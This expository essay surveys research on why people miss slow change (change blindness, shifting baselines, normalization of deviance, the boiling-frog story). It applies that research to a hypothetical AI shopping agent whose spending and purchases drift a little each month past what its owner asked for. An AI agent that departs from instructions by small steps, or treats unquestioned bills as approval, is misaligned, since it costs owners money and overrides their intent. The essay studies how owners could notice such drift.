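# Why people miss slow change, and whether owners would notice an AI agent's spending drift

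## What slow drift is and how it can go uncorrected

Slow drift is a change that comes in steps too small to prompt a reaction singly, though together they add up to a change that would. Psychologists, fisheries scientists and sociologists have all studied people who let changes of this sort pass, and they explain the failure in quite different ways. The subject has a newer application in AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, here including payments, toward goals someone has given them. An agent's spending can move away from what its owner wanted a little at a time. (The owner is the person or organization whose money the agent spends and whose intent it should follow.)

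Suppose the owner of a small design firm has an AI agent restock the office for $1,000 a month. The instructions ask for recycled paper from a local mill and for one particular coffee. Each month the agent spends $20 more than the month before, so after a year the monthly bill is $1,240. The agent's purchases change too. One month the mill is out of stock, so the agent orders recycled paper from a national chain, and it keeps ordering there. By summer the paper is only partly recycled. The agent also switches to a similar roast from another brand, then to whatever coffee the chain has on offer. Each order is enough like the previous one that an owner who glanced at it would probably not question it. If the agent had gone straight from the first month's order to the last and added $240 to the bill, the same owner would have wanted an explanation.

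Drift counts as a failure only if the owner would have objected to the whole change had it come all at once. Prices rise and suppliers close, and an owner who would have approved the final basket on the first day has lost nothing by not reacting. This test is harder to apply than it looks, because the owner's wishes can also change during the year. If the owner has got used to the new coffee after twelve months, it is unclear whether to go by what they want now or what they wanted when they wrote the instructions.

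### Drift in amount and drift in content

The example shows two separate problems. Drift in amount is a slow change in how much the agent spends, and drift in content is a slow change in what it buys or from whom.

Drift in amount is easier to check than drift in content, because the amount is a single number. The owner or a bank's spending alert can compare any month's total with any other's. Content has no such number. Orders differ in maker, grade, seller, delivery terms and much else, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. Content can also drift while the total stays flat or even falls. If the agent switched to cheaper paper, for example, the accounts would show a saving. A monthly spending cap a little above $1,000 would stop the drift in amount within the year but might never affect the drift in content.

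There is also a logical difficulty. The second paper can be close to the first and the third close to the second, while the third is nothing like the first. This is the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and has to say which grain's removal ended the heap. An owner looking for the order that first broke the instructions has much the same problem. For the amount spent, the owner can solve it by setting a limit, however arbitrary. But a limit on what is bought has to be put into words ("at least 80 percent recycled"), and the substitutions can then continue in any quality the words left out.

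### The four steps of a correction

Either kind of drift gets corrected only if the owner notices the change, compares it with the right baseline, and judges the difference to be wrong, and someone then acts. Any of these steps can fail on its own, and researchers have proposed a different mechanism for each failure.

A $20 rise doesn't attract attention, and the owner may not open the statement at all. The mechanism most often cited to explain such misses is change blindness, the failure to notice a change, sometimes a very large one, in something one is looking at. The idea comes from vision research in the 1990s. *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) showed that people have great trouble finding the difference between two alternating photographs if a brief blank separates them.

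A baseline is the earlier state against which a person judges the present one. In the example, the right baseline is the original instruction and the first month's bill, but last month's bill is the easiest to use, and the agent's spending never differs from that by more than $20. In shifting baseline syndrome, people lower their idea of what is normal because they have forgotten, or never knew, the earlier state. The idea comes from fisheries science, where Daniel Pauly applied it in the 1990s to researchers who took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level.

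The owner may compare the first order with the latest, see every difference, and still not class the change as wrong, deciding that "similar" covers it. Prevalence-induced concept change would interfere at this point. A category widens as its instances become rare and narrows as they become common, so an owner whose account is full of substitutions may stop counting the mild ones. The slippery-slope effect would also interfere here. It is a claimed tendency to commit or accept wrongdoing more readily when it grows by small steps.

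An owner may know exactly what has happened and think it is wrong, but not act because last month turned out fine and fixing the instructions would take an afternoon. In a larger firm, the employee who reads the statements may have no authority over the agent. An organization may also come to accept departures from its own standard, which is called normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in the 1990s in a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986.

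Normalization of deviance only partly fits the last step, action. In the University of Chicago Press blog's account of Vaughan's idea, people slowly reclassify as "okay" what they had once classed as "not okay", which is a failure of classification. It belongs with action mainly because it starts with people who have already noticed the departure, know that it is one, and carry on.

The steps need not come in this order, either. *Change blindness*, a 2005 review by Simons and Rensink, distinguishes perceiving a change as it happens from inferring it afterwards by comparing what one sees now with a long-term memory. The owner in the example can only infer a change, because the bill arrives as separate figures a month apart. So a comparison can come first and draw the owner's attention to the change, as when an owner doing the annual accounts happens to put January's figure beside December's.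 This puts the owner in a better position than a viewer hunting for a change in a photograph, provided the owner still has January's figure and some reason to look at it.

### Different failures on different timescales

Change blindness, shifting baselines and normalization of deviance have little in common beyond the outcome, though writers on gradual change often mention them together as though each confirmed the others. Change blindness happens within seconds, in one person's mind. Shifting baselines develop over years or from one generation to the next. Normalization of deviance develops over the history of an organization, with its meetings, paperwork and deadlines. Vaughan later described the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as the end of a "gradual slide".

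These people differ in how much they would learn from seeing the original state again. Simons and Rensink describe an experiment in which a building faded out of a photograph over 12 seconds. Many viewers missed the change, but realized that the building had gone when they saw the first version again. A young fisheries scientist has no memory of the earlier abundance and can learn of it only if somebody wrote it down. The NASA engineers would have learned nothing from seeing a photograph of an undamaged seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they already knew about the trouble with the O-rings (seals in the joints of the booster rockets) and had added a heat-resistant putty to deal with it. As the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

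Change blindness can occur even when a change is sudden, and most of the experiments hide a sudden change behind a flicker, a blink or an eye movement. A sudden change normally produces a transient, a brief flicker or motion signal that draws attention to the spot, but in the flicker experiments a blank screen masks it. Rensink (2018), in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, recalls that the changes became easy to see once the blanks were removed. A gradual change escapes notice for a related reason, since it produces little or no transient. The experiments therefore show that people miss changes when no signal draws their attention, and slow changes are one case of that. This is a narrower claim than "people do not notice slow change", and it concerns things in plain view.

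Simons and Rensink criticize some vision researchers for concluding from missed changes that the mind stores hardly any picture of a scene, since viewers might store a detailed picture and fail to compare it with the new one. It is a much larger leap from a missed building to an unread invoice. Evidence for one of the other mechanisms doesn't establish another either. For example, the Challenger case cannot show that a bookkeeper would overlook a $20 rise, nor can the decline of remembered fish stocks show that a firm would knowingly put up with the wrong paper. If an owner lets an agent's spending drift for a year, the cause might be any of these failures, several at once, or none of them, because the owner was just busy.

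### The frog in slowly heated water

The most familiar illustration of slow drift is the story that a frog dropped into boiling water will leap out, but a frog in slowly heated water will sit there until it cooks. The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007) quotes the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who called the story "definitely an urban myth". Al Gore told it with a cartoon frog in the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and United Nations officials have used it to warn of complacency about global warming.

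The myth does have origins in laboratory experiments. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes, and an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. Three years later Heinzmann took 90 minutes to heat water from about 21 to 37.5 °C and reported that a normal frog made no attempt to escape. In one of Carl Fratscher's 1875 trials, the water warmed even more slowly, from 20 to 38 °C in two hours and sixteen minutes, and the frog stayed put until it stopped breathing. In another, he turned up the flame partway through, and the frog became agitated and tried to leave. William Sedgwick, who reviewed these experiments in 1888, thought the heating rate explained the conflicting results.

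Modern work mostly contradicts the boiling-frog story. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) put young bullfrogs one at a time into a dry metal container with a lid the frogs could easily move, and warmed it. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. The warming rate ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute across the trials and had no detectable effect on the temperature at which the frogs left. They left only 0.9 °C below the average temperature at which a separate group of hydrated frogs, kept warming by the researchers, lost the ability to turn themselves over (36.8 °C). But of 15 frogs severely dehydrated, to 80 percent of their hydrated weight, eight stayed in the container and died, although frogs in that state can still move.

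This does not quite settle the question. Heinzmann's rate was about 0.18 °C a minute, which falls inside the modern range, but Fratscher's was nearer 0.13, and both of them used water. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a 2025 paper on treefrog embryos, notes that biologists know little about how warming rate affects the temperature at which animals choose to leave. The old results also have a possible mechanism. Craig Montell and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara found that TRPA1, a heat-sensing protein in fruit fly larvae, responds strongly to fast warming and weakly to slow warming, because during slow warming the process that switches it off keeps pace with the one that switches it on. Montell thinks frogs may have something similar, but this is still conjecture. A healthy frog with a way out will leave at any warming rate tested in the 2020 experiment, but nobody seems to have repeated the old trials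 at the very slowest rates under modern conditions.

Whether frogs stay in a warming can or leave it doesn't show whether owners would notice rising bills. A frog has to sense heat and move. An owner with a year of statements has to remember or look up an old figure, compare it with an instruction, decide whether the difference matters and then act. The hydrated bullfrogs also don't fit the story's moral, because they left at about the same body temperature however gradually they reached it. Similarly, an owner who wrote down a spending limit in the first month and kept to it would act at about the same level of spending, however slowly it rose.

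## Change blindness: why a slow change draws no attention

The transient that comes with a sudden change only shows the viewer where to look. To find out what changed, they still have to compare what is there now with what was there a moment ago.

Attention matters to the comparison because people seem to keep a stable picture only of what they attend to. Under this idea, which vision researchers call coherence theory, a viewer who wasn't attending to the part of the scene that changed has no earlier version of it to compare with the new one (*Detecting Unidentified Changes*, 2014). Rensink and colleagues had proposed in 1997 that new input overwrites the memory of anything unattended.

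Experimenters can therefore stop people from seeing a change by hiding its transient or by making the change so slow that it hardly produces one.

### Hiding the transient

The flicker method hides a change by showing a blank screen between photographs. The blanks make the whole screen flicker, so viewers miss the smaller flicker of the change itself. In the 1997 experiments, each photograph stayed on the screen for 240 milliseconds and each blank for 80, and the cycle repeated until the viewer found the change or a minute had passed. Viewers found the change in 0.9 seconds on average when there were no blanks. With blanks, the time depended on what had changed. Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Changes to things that at least three of them mentioned took 4.7 seconds to find, and changes to things that none of them mentioned took 10.9 seconds, even though these changes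 covered a larger area. For a few pictures, people searched for more than 50 seconds.

Rensink and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. Showing the pictures for more than twice as long barely helped, so the problem wasn't that viewers had too little time to memorize them. Viewers found the change far sooner when they saw a word naming the changed object before the trial began, so the flicker wasn't making the object too hard to see. Without that word, they knew that something would change but didn't know where to look.

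A blank also covers the picture, so it might wipe the viewer's memory of the scene. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) avoided this problem by leaving the photograph on the screen and flashing a few shapes on it at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windshield. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) point out in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* that the transient was still there in these displays, and anyone who knew where to look could see the change happen. The splashes drew other viewers' attention elsewhere, so they still missed many changes, though fewer than with a blank.

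### Slowing the change down

Until 2000, every published demonstration of change blindness had relied on a disruption, such as a blank, a blink or a cut in a film. Simons and colleagues removed the disruption by making 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved smoothly into another, so that a chimney, for example, faded off a roof. Nothing else in the picture moved. The viewers knew that an object would appear or disappear, searched for it throughout, and clicked on its location at the end. Another group saw the original photograph for just over 11 seconds, then a gray screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered photograph. A second experiment repeated both conditions with objects that changed color.

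In *Change Blindness to Gradual Changes in Facial Expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) applied the method to facial expressions, which people are supposed to be good at reading. Their photographs showed three actors. In some trials, one actor's expression changed over 12 seconds from neutral to emotional, or the reverse. In others, a piece of clothing or a background object changed color. The researchers told viewers to look for a gradual change.

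Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment, described in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*. They made 20-second cartoon videos in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, changed color over 16 seconds. The analysis covered 923 people, who each watched one video and then described any changes they had seen.

| Study | What changed | Time taken | Noticed when slow | Noticed across a blank | Noticed when quick |
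|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | An object appeared or disappeared | 12 seconds | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Simons and colleagues | An object's color | 12 seconds | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| David and colleagues | A facial expression | 12 seconds | 15% | About three times as many | 84% |
| Frey and colleagues | The color of a large central area | 16 seconds | 12% | Not tested | Nearly 80% (yellow to orange only) |

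Viewers noticed slow changes less often than quick ones in every row, usually by a wide margin. But they still found 64 percent of the slowly changing objects in the top row, which limits the claim that people don't notice slow change. The fading probably helped them, because an object that is fading in or out becomes half-transparent, which looks wrong in a photograph. When an object slowly changed color, every shade along the way was plausible, and detection fell to 31 percent. Some of those detections may have been lucky guesses, since a separate group, who saw only one picture from each pair and had to guess which object would change color, clicked on the right one 20 percent of the time.

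Different scoring explains part of the gap between 64 percent and 15 percent. Simons and colleagues (2000) counted any click close enough to the change as a detection. David and colleagues (2006) also required viewers to describe what had changed, and excluded trials on which viewers said they had guessed. Comparisons within each study are safer. In the 2006 study, viewers missed slow changes more often than changes hidden by a blank screen, for both faces and colors. In the 2000 study this was true only for colors, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

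Each video in the cartoon study also contained one to three quick changes, each lasting a second. Viewers reported 44 percent of those, so they were evidently making some effort. To test whether the quick changes drew attention away from the slow one, Frey and colleagues ran a version without them. Its 58 viewers saw three videos each and noticed four of the 174 slow changes. The researchers also showed 132 people five videos each and asked about changes after each one, which might have put them on guard. Four people noticed a slow change, and none of them noticed another. These rates are low partly because the researchers chose videos whose slow change nobody had spotted before, so the 12 percent from the first experiment is a fairer figure.

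The colors made a large difference. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, but about a quarter of viewers noticed blue turning to yellow. Both changes took 16 seconds, so the bigger one, blue to yellow, was also faster and may have come closer to producing a transient. Frey and colleagues suggest another reason, that bigger changes can pass through a color with its own name. Purple turned visibly pink on its way to orange, and viewers often mentioned pink. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

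In the 2000 experiments, the area of the changed region had no detectable relation to whether viewers found a slow change. *Change Blindness in Proximity-Aware Mobile Interfaces* (Brock, Quigley and Kristensson, 2018) reports a similar result for a hand-held tablet. Sixteen people moved the tablet away from their faces and back while a road, label or symbol on a map disappeared and returned. They missed 64 percent of the changes when the item faded and 42 percent when it disappeared at once, and large items were as easy to miss as small ones when they faded. However, the speed of the changes called "gradual" varies widely in this literature. These fades lasted only a short part of the arm movement, probably under a second. The moving screen would also have hidden some of the transients even without a fade, which is presumably why people missed so many of the sudden changes.

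### What people remember of the earlier state

A slow change can also come in separate steps with a gap after each one, which is closer to the position of an owner who gets a monthly statement. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, turned the viewpoint of a scene one degree at a time. According to Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010), in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*, a blank of a second and a half separated the steps, and half the viewers were still unaware of any change when the scene had turned 48 degrees. In another version, the scene turned 20 or 30 degrees without the viewer noticing and then jumped straight back to the original view, and most people saw the jump. So their memory of the scene had changed as it turned, and the original view now looked wrong to them.

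Berberian and colleagues found that people's actions can follow a change they don't report. They showed students a pattern of 12 dots for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory with a mouse, 16 times in all. The researchers told one group of 15 students that the pattern would stay the same, but turned it two degrees between attempts, for a total of 30. Eleven of the 15 reported nothing unusual. Yet the patterns this group built had turned by about 23 degrees on average, and those who noticed nothing turned theirs as much as people who knew of a change. When the researchers later turned the pattern the full 30 degrees in one step, all 15 noticed.

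Another 15 students, who knew the pattern would vary, all reported that it had. This is weak evidence that a warning cures the blindness, because they may only have been repeating what they had heard, and just two of them said that the pattern was rotating. A second experiment tested the effect of a warning better. The pattern turned by two degrees on half of 30 trials. The researchers told people that it would sometimes change, and asked after every trial whether it just had. People said yes on 14 percent of trials whether or not the pattern had turned, so they couldn't tell a two-degree step from no step at all. Afterwards none of them said that the pattern had rotated, but their reconstructions had turned by about 22 degrees.

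According to the 1997 account, a person who remembers the pattern well enough to rebuild it still doesn't realize that it has moved because there is no old version left to compare. Later researchers found that people can remember both the old and new versions and still miss a sudden change, which suggests that they never compare the two. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also holds for slow changes, using the same kind of cartoon video. As soon as the video ended, the researchers covered the colored area, then showed a picture and asked whether the area matched the way it had looked just before the cover appeared. A plain gray cover leaves a viewer's very brief visual memory intact, while a busy cartoon cover wipes it out.

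After the gray cover, people were more likely to accept the final color than the initial one. After the cartoon cover, they accepted the two equally often, and accepted a completely different color less often than either. In a further experiment the color never changed, and after the cartoon cover people accepted a similar shade they had never seen about as readily as the actual color. Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers have a precise memory that lasts only moments and a durable one that is too rough for them to distinguish the beginning of the change from the end. If so, viewers would have missed the change even if they had compared the two. In their second experiment, 96.6 percent of 417 people failed to report the slow change, although the researchers had just asked them about the area that was changing.

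Frey and colleagues point out that if rough memory is the limit, people should notice a slow change between two very different colors, since even a rough memory is enough to tell those apart. If people miss the change, the more likely problem is that they don't compare. In the researchers' own earlier experiment, three-quarters of viewers missed a change between blue and yellow, which are about as different as two colors get. That experiment was not designed to test memory, but the result suggests that many people fail to compare even when they could.

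A newer proposal does not rely on the comparison. *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* (2026) argues that the older theories all assume a "before" and an "after", which someone watching continuously does not have. It explains the blindness by serial dependence, the tendency to see a thing as more like what one just saw than it really is. On this view, a slowly changing object always looks closer to its past state than it is, so the viewer sees less change.

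### How sure people are that they would notice

People think they are much better at detecting changes than they are. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons studied this tendency and named it "change blindness blindness" in 2000. David and colleagues connect it with a strong belief that our view of the world is complete and accurate.

This belief may itself cause some of the misses. Simons and colleagues suggest that viewers of a slow film expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they wait for one that does. Viewers who know that a blank is coming realize they will have to remember the first picture, so they study it. This would explain why people were better at spotting color changes across a blank than in a slow film. The researchers call this speculation, but one woman's behavior in a pilot study fits it. She realized that the changes were not catching her attention, and from then on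 she studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the film was over, and looked again.

In the dot-pattern experiments, people who missed the change had little doubt about what they had seen. Afterwards Berberian and colleagues asked the students to pick out what they had seen from five patterns and to rate their confidence from 0 to 3. The 11 who had missed the rotation each picked a single pattern. Three chose the one from the start, four the one from the middle and four the one from the end. Their average confidence was 2.2, close to the 2.4 of a group whose pattern had stayed the same. In the second experiment, people were as confident when they missed a change as when they correctly reported no change.

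This overconfidence seems to have a limit. The viewers in David and colleagues' study, who knew that every film contained a gradual change, were justifiably less confident than those who saw a blank. People who know there is something to find can tell that they haven't found it. An owner doesn't usually know that an agent's spending is drifting, so the feeling that everything looks normal is very weak evidence that it is.

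### From pictures to ledgers

None of these experiments involved money, and their detection rates can't be used to estimate how many owners would notice a rising bill. The films lasted seconds, and the viewers could not look back at the first picture. But the owner of the design firm can still look up January's $1,000 in the ledger in December.

Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, distinguishes change, which happens to one thing over time, from difference, which holds between two things that can be side by side. The viewers had to detect a change, but the owner only has to see a difference, and nobody with $1,000 and $1,240 on the same page would mistake one for the other. The perceptual and memory-based explanations therefore mostly stop applying once the amounts are written down, because new entries don't overwrite old ones and a printed $1,240 doesn't look closer to last month's $1,220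 than it is. A warning should also help the owner more than it helped the students with the dots, who had only their memories to check.

As in the laboratory, the change itself does not prompt a comparison. A bill for $1,060 that follows one for $1,040 looks ordinary and gives the owner no reason to check January's. The owner is probably worse off than the people in the laboratory, who were mostly looking for a change and had nothing else to do. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) argues that viewers who don't know they will need to spot a change prepare to take in the scene in general, which makes them less likely to notice one. Someone who opens a statement to see whether the card payment went through is likewise not looking for a change in spending. An owner who is also confident of noticing anything odd has even less reason to look up the old figures.

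The ledger helps less with drift in content, because it records only part of each purchase. A line that reads "copy paper, 10 reams" fits both the recycled paper from the local mill and the partly recycled paper from the national chain, just as the rough, durable memory in the cartoon experiments matched every stage of the change. An owner who compared January's line with December's would not see that the paper had changed. The seller's name would reveal the switch to the chain, but the owner could find the recycled share only if someone had kept the original orders or product descriptions.

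Some owners may rarely look at a ledger and instead follow the agent's spending on a live chart. The vision experiments apply more directly in that case, particularly if the chart redraws smoothly and shows no earlier figures. Brock and colleagues advise designers not to present important changes gradually, especially on a device that may be moving. But a smooth animation lasts only seconds, and the $20 a month would be just as easy to miss on a chart that updated in jumps, because each jump would be small.

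## Shifting baselines: when the standard of comparison moves

An owner who looks back through old bills still has to choose one to compare with, and that choice can determine whether spending seems to have drifted. Daniel Pauly's 1995 essay on fisheries is about experts who chose a starting point that was too recent.

In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2018) set out the argument that each fisheries scientist judges losses from the start of their own career, so the next one takes stocks that have already shrunk as the starting point. Suppose a stock falls by 30 percent during each of three careers. Each scientist records a 30 percent loss without forgetting or miscounting anything, but the stock has lost about two-thirds of its fish overall. In a later article for The Solutions Journal, Pauly wrote that people commonly ignore the baselines of earlier generations, "and thus the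 standard by which we assess change also changes".

People observed this pattern before it had a name. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) quote H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who in 1903 considered fishers' answers to a question about whether the supply of Murray cod was falling. He noted the "remarkable evenness" with which opinion changed from the younger fishers to the older ones.

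The starting point matters in practice because managers use it to set their targets. People have exploited the Dogger Bank, a shallow part of the North Sea, since before the 16th century, and its fish have been declining for a long time. Yet its conservation targets rest on present-day data alone, according to Soga and Gaston. For snapper in eastern Australia, by contrast, researchers reconstructed catches from up to 60 years before the official stock assessment began, and Alleway and colleagues report that managers then moved the start of their model to an earlier date.

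### Never knowing and forgetting

Sarah Papworth and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that a baseline can shift in two ways. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state, and those who did haven't told them about it. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change adjust so completely that they believe things were always as they are now. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction.

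Papworth and colleagues also set conditions for diagnosing either kind of amnesia. The environment must have changed, and the changes people report must be consistent with the records. If younger or less experienced people then describe the past differently from older ones, the cause may be generational amnesia. If people think present conditions also held in a past they lived through, personal amnesia is more likely. In one of the team's cases, a village in Yorkshire, younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous 20 years, which fits generational amnesia.

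Much of the other evidence comes from fishing communities. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Soga and Gaston note that fish stocks there had fallen by at least 60 percent in 50 years. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species, and four times as many depleted fishing sites, as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

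Older fishers have had more years in which to see species disappear, so they would list more of them even if everyone remembered perfectly. The best-day catches also come from the fishers' own memories, and they may exaggerate a great catch. The stronger evidence for a shifting baseline is that few of the young fishers realized large fish had ever been common, although they could still have asked people who had caught them.

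Personal amnesia has been harder to find. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Lizzie Jones and colleagues looked for both kinds with a large online questionnaire that asked people how common ten British bird species were compared with when they were 18. Euronews (2020) reported that older people judged the changes in their own lifetimes more accurately. Only a few participants showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). They knew well how common the birds were at the time of the survey but remembered no change. Older people were also more likely to support protecting two of the declining species, the house sparrow and the tree pipit.

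Jones and colleagues were right to check what people knew about the present, since someone who answers "no change" may simply know nothing about birds. The check rules out that explanation, but it can't distinguish someone who noticed the decline and later forgot it from someone who never noticed it.

Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, ran into the same difficulty in the Black Forest in Germany. They asked 311 people how eight kinds of tree and ten bird species had fared since each person turned 18, and compared the answers with forestry statistics and bird counts for the same years. Only 34 percent of the 4,095 answers were right. In 1,219 answers, people reported no change where the records showed one, and in another 1,110 they got the direction or size of the change wrong.

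The researchers call the missed changes "change blindness", a looser use of the term than in vision experiments, since respondents couldn't see the forest of 1980 when they answered. They reserve "shifted baseline" for changes that people noticed but misjudged, which also differs from Pauly's usage. These differences in terminology make it hard to combine findings across studies.

In the Black Forest study, age made almost no difference to how much change people missed, and if anything, people over 60 missed slightly more. The study could not have detected generational amnesia because each person answered only for their own adult life. However, Jones and colleagues asked about the same span and found that older people did better. The samples may explain the conflict, since Munteanu and colleagues recruited many people with an interest in nature. Their records were also imperfect, because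 the trends for roughly the last ten years were extrapolations. On the present evidence, people are often wrong about slow changes in their own lifetimes, and it isn't clear that getting older helps.

People in the Black Forest were better at spotting declines than increases. Munteanu and colleagues suggest that bad news makes a stronger impression than good news. If so, an owner might notice a rising bill more easily than a growing bird population, because the bill is a loss. But we can't determine from a survey of birds and trees whether people noticed declines more because the numbers fell or because the change was unpleasant.

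### Why the earlier state drops out of view

Soga and Gaston attribute shifting baselines to lack of data, loss of contact with nature and loss of familiarity with it. They regard lack of data as the most basic cause. Most European wildlife monitoring schemes began late in the 20th century, when human pressure on wildlife had already passed half its current level. Without older figures, people have to rely on their own experience.

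Contact matters because people can only remember a state they encountered, and children now spend much less time outdoors than earlier generations did. Soga and Gaston use "familiarity" to mean knowledge such as the ability to tell bird species apart. Even someone who walks often won't notice that there are fewer tree pipits if they can't recognize one.

Contact with nature alone may do less than this account suggests. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 residents of Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, China, and checked their answers against measurements of green space, water quality and fish. In most cases, direct contact with nature didn't give people a better understanding of how it had changed. Residents who took an interest in local nature and spent longer on each visit were better informed. Those who relied on television and other media tended to be less accurate.

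How fully the fish in Harbin's river seem to have recovered also depends on the starting year. Official documents put the number of species at 79 in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. A resident who arrived in 2000 has seen the number nearly double, while someone who remembers the 1970s knows that the river still has 15 fewer species than it did then. They could reasonably disagree about whether the restoration is finished.

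An owner who hands the shopping to an AI agent loses both contact with the purchases and familiarity with them. Someone who used to order the printer paper knew roughly what it cost, which mill made it and how well it ran in the printer. After a year of leaving it to the agent, they may know only that there is paper in the cupboard. Even with a full ledger, they may no longer know enough to notice that a supplier or grade is unusual.

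Soga and Gaston also describe a feedback loop. People who accept a degraded environment have less reason to protect it, so it degrades further, and the next generation takes that worse state as its baseline. An owner's tolerance could have a similar effect if the agent, or the employee who supervises it, treated each bill that nobody questioned as approval for the next.

### Ignorance of the past and a moved standard

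Many of the studies cited for shifting baselines show only that some people know less than others about the past. People who don't know how many fish there used to be may still agree with those who do about what a healthy sea requires. One way to test whether young fishers' standard has moved would be to show them the old catch records. It has moved if they dismiss the old catches as a fluke and call today's normal, but if the records horrify them, they only lacked information.

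*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), the largest review of the subject, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of what people perceived. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in nine, and the other 13 were unclear or conflicting. However, these totals combine two kinds of measure. In some studies, people reported what condition they considered normal or healthy, which tests the standard directly. In others, they reported how much things had changed, which Soga and Gaston call a more indirect approach.

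The review also counted the direction of each result, regardless of its size or statistical significance. Of the measures with a clear direction, 22 of 23 on the depletion of natural resources such as fish fit the theory, compared with 24 of 31 on climate. The difference may be because fish stocks fell more steeply. But fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who didn't find one never published. The studies in the review scored 2 out of 5 for quality on average.

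A few studies come closer to examining the standard of comparison. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 percent of older beach fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, recognized that one species of shark was overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. The beginners' mistaken belief about the past also served as their standard, and anyone who thinks a shark is naturally rare has no reason to be troubled when there are few of them.

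In north-central Arizona, a century without fires had made the pine forests unusually dense. People who lived near them were less willing than others to support thinning. The researchers inferred that these residents had grown used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a thinned one as healthy. This looks like a shifted baseline, but the residents may have had other reasons to oppose thinning, such as the smoke and felled trees.

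The most direct test found no shift. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), Jones and colleagues asked 44 British bird conservation managers and volunteers about the current, maximum and target abundance of six species. A target is a standard, so if Pauly was right, people who started recently should have set lower ones. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. For one of the six species, they found signs that the baseline had risen.

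That result counts against applying Pauly's argument to everyone who manages something over a long period, especially people who have monitoring data. Alleway and colleagues also say that evidence is lacking for why baselines shift systematically and go unnoticed. There is a much stronger case that generations differ in knowledge than that they differ in standards.

The objection loses some of its force when a standard refers to the past. The wording of rules like "keep the river as it naturally was" and "keep spending at its usual level" never changes, but what they require depends on what people think was natural or usual. An owner with the second rule could follow it faithfully for years while the permitted amount gradually rose. An owner whose rule is "spend no more than $1,100 a month" doesn't have this problem. Neither owner has loosened their idea of what counts as wrong, which is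 a separate mechanism.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Surveys about the past always risk testing memory or knowledge instead of the baseline people use. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues avoided this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019) by looking at what people found worth mentioning. They counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016.

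The researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as the reference for each county and week of the year. Some places and seasons had warmed a good deal since then, while others had warmed little or cooled. A given departure from the reference drew less comment where recent years had brought similar temperatures. If people judged the weather against the distant past, it should have drawn the same amount of comment everywhere.

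In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference at first prompted extra tweets about the weather, but it no longer did after more than five years of such cold. Comments on unusual heat in humid places faded even sooner, though those estimates were less precise. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judged the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the period two to four years earlier counted most.

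The temperatures bothered people no less than before. The researchers also scored the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, using the positive and negative words in them. Extreme temperatures still went with a worse mood after five to ten years in a row, long after people had stopped remarking on them. People may therefore stop protesting a change without having adjusted to it successfully. An owner might stop commenting on a high bill, for example, and still be short of money at the end of every month.

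Tweets are an imperfect guide to what people believe. Someone can remember milder summers and see no point in posting about the sixth hot one. The study also compared places, so it doesn't show that any individual's baseline moved. In *2024 was the hottest year ever* (Stone, 2025), the climate communication researcher Ed Maibach says that people do notice a change in the local weather if they have lived in the area long enough. In the same article, the psychologist Adam Aron doubts that forgetting is what holds back action on climate change, because many people who know about the crisis don't act either.

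In a simple comparison between counties, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was correlated with departures from the recent baseline, even after they accounted for how much each county had warmed since the 1980s. They call this result preliminary. It suggests that the recent baseline affects people's beliefs as well as their small talk, but it doesn't show that anyone had forgotten the earlier climate.

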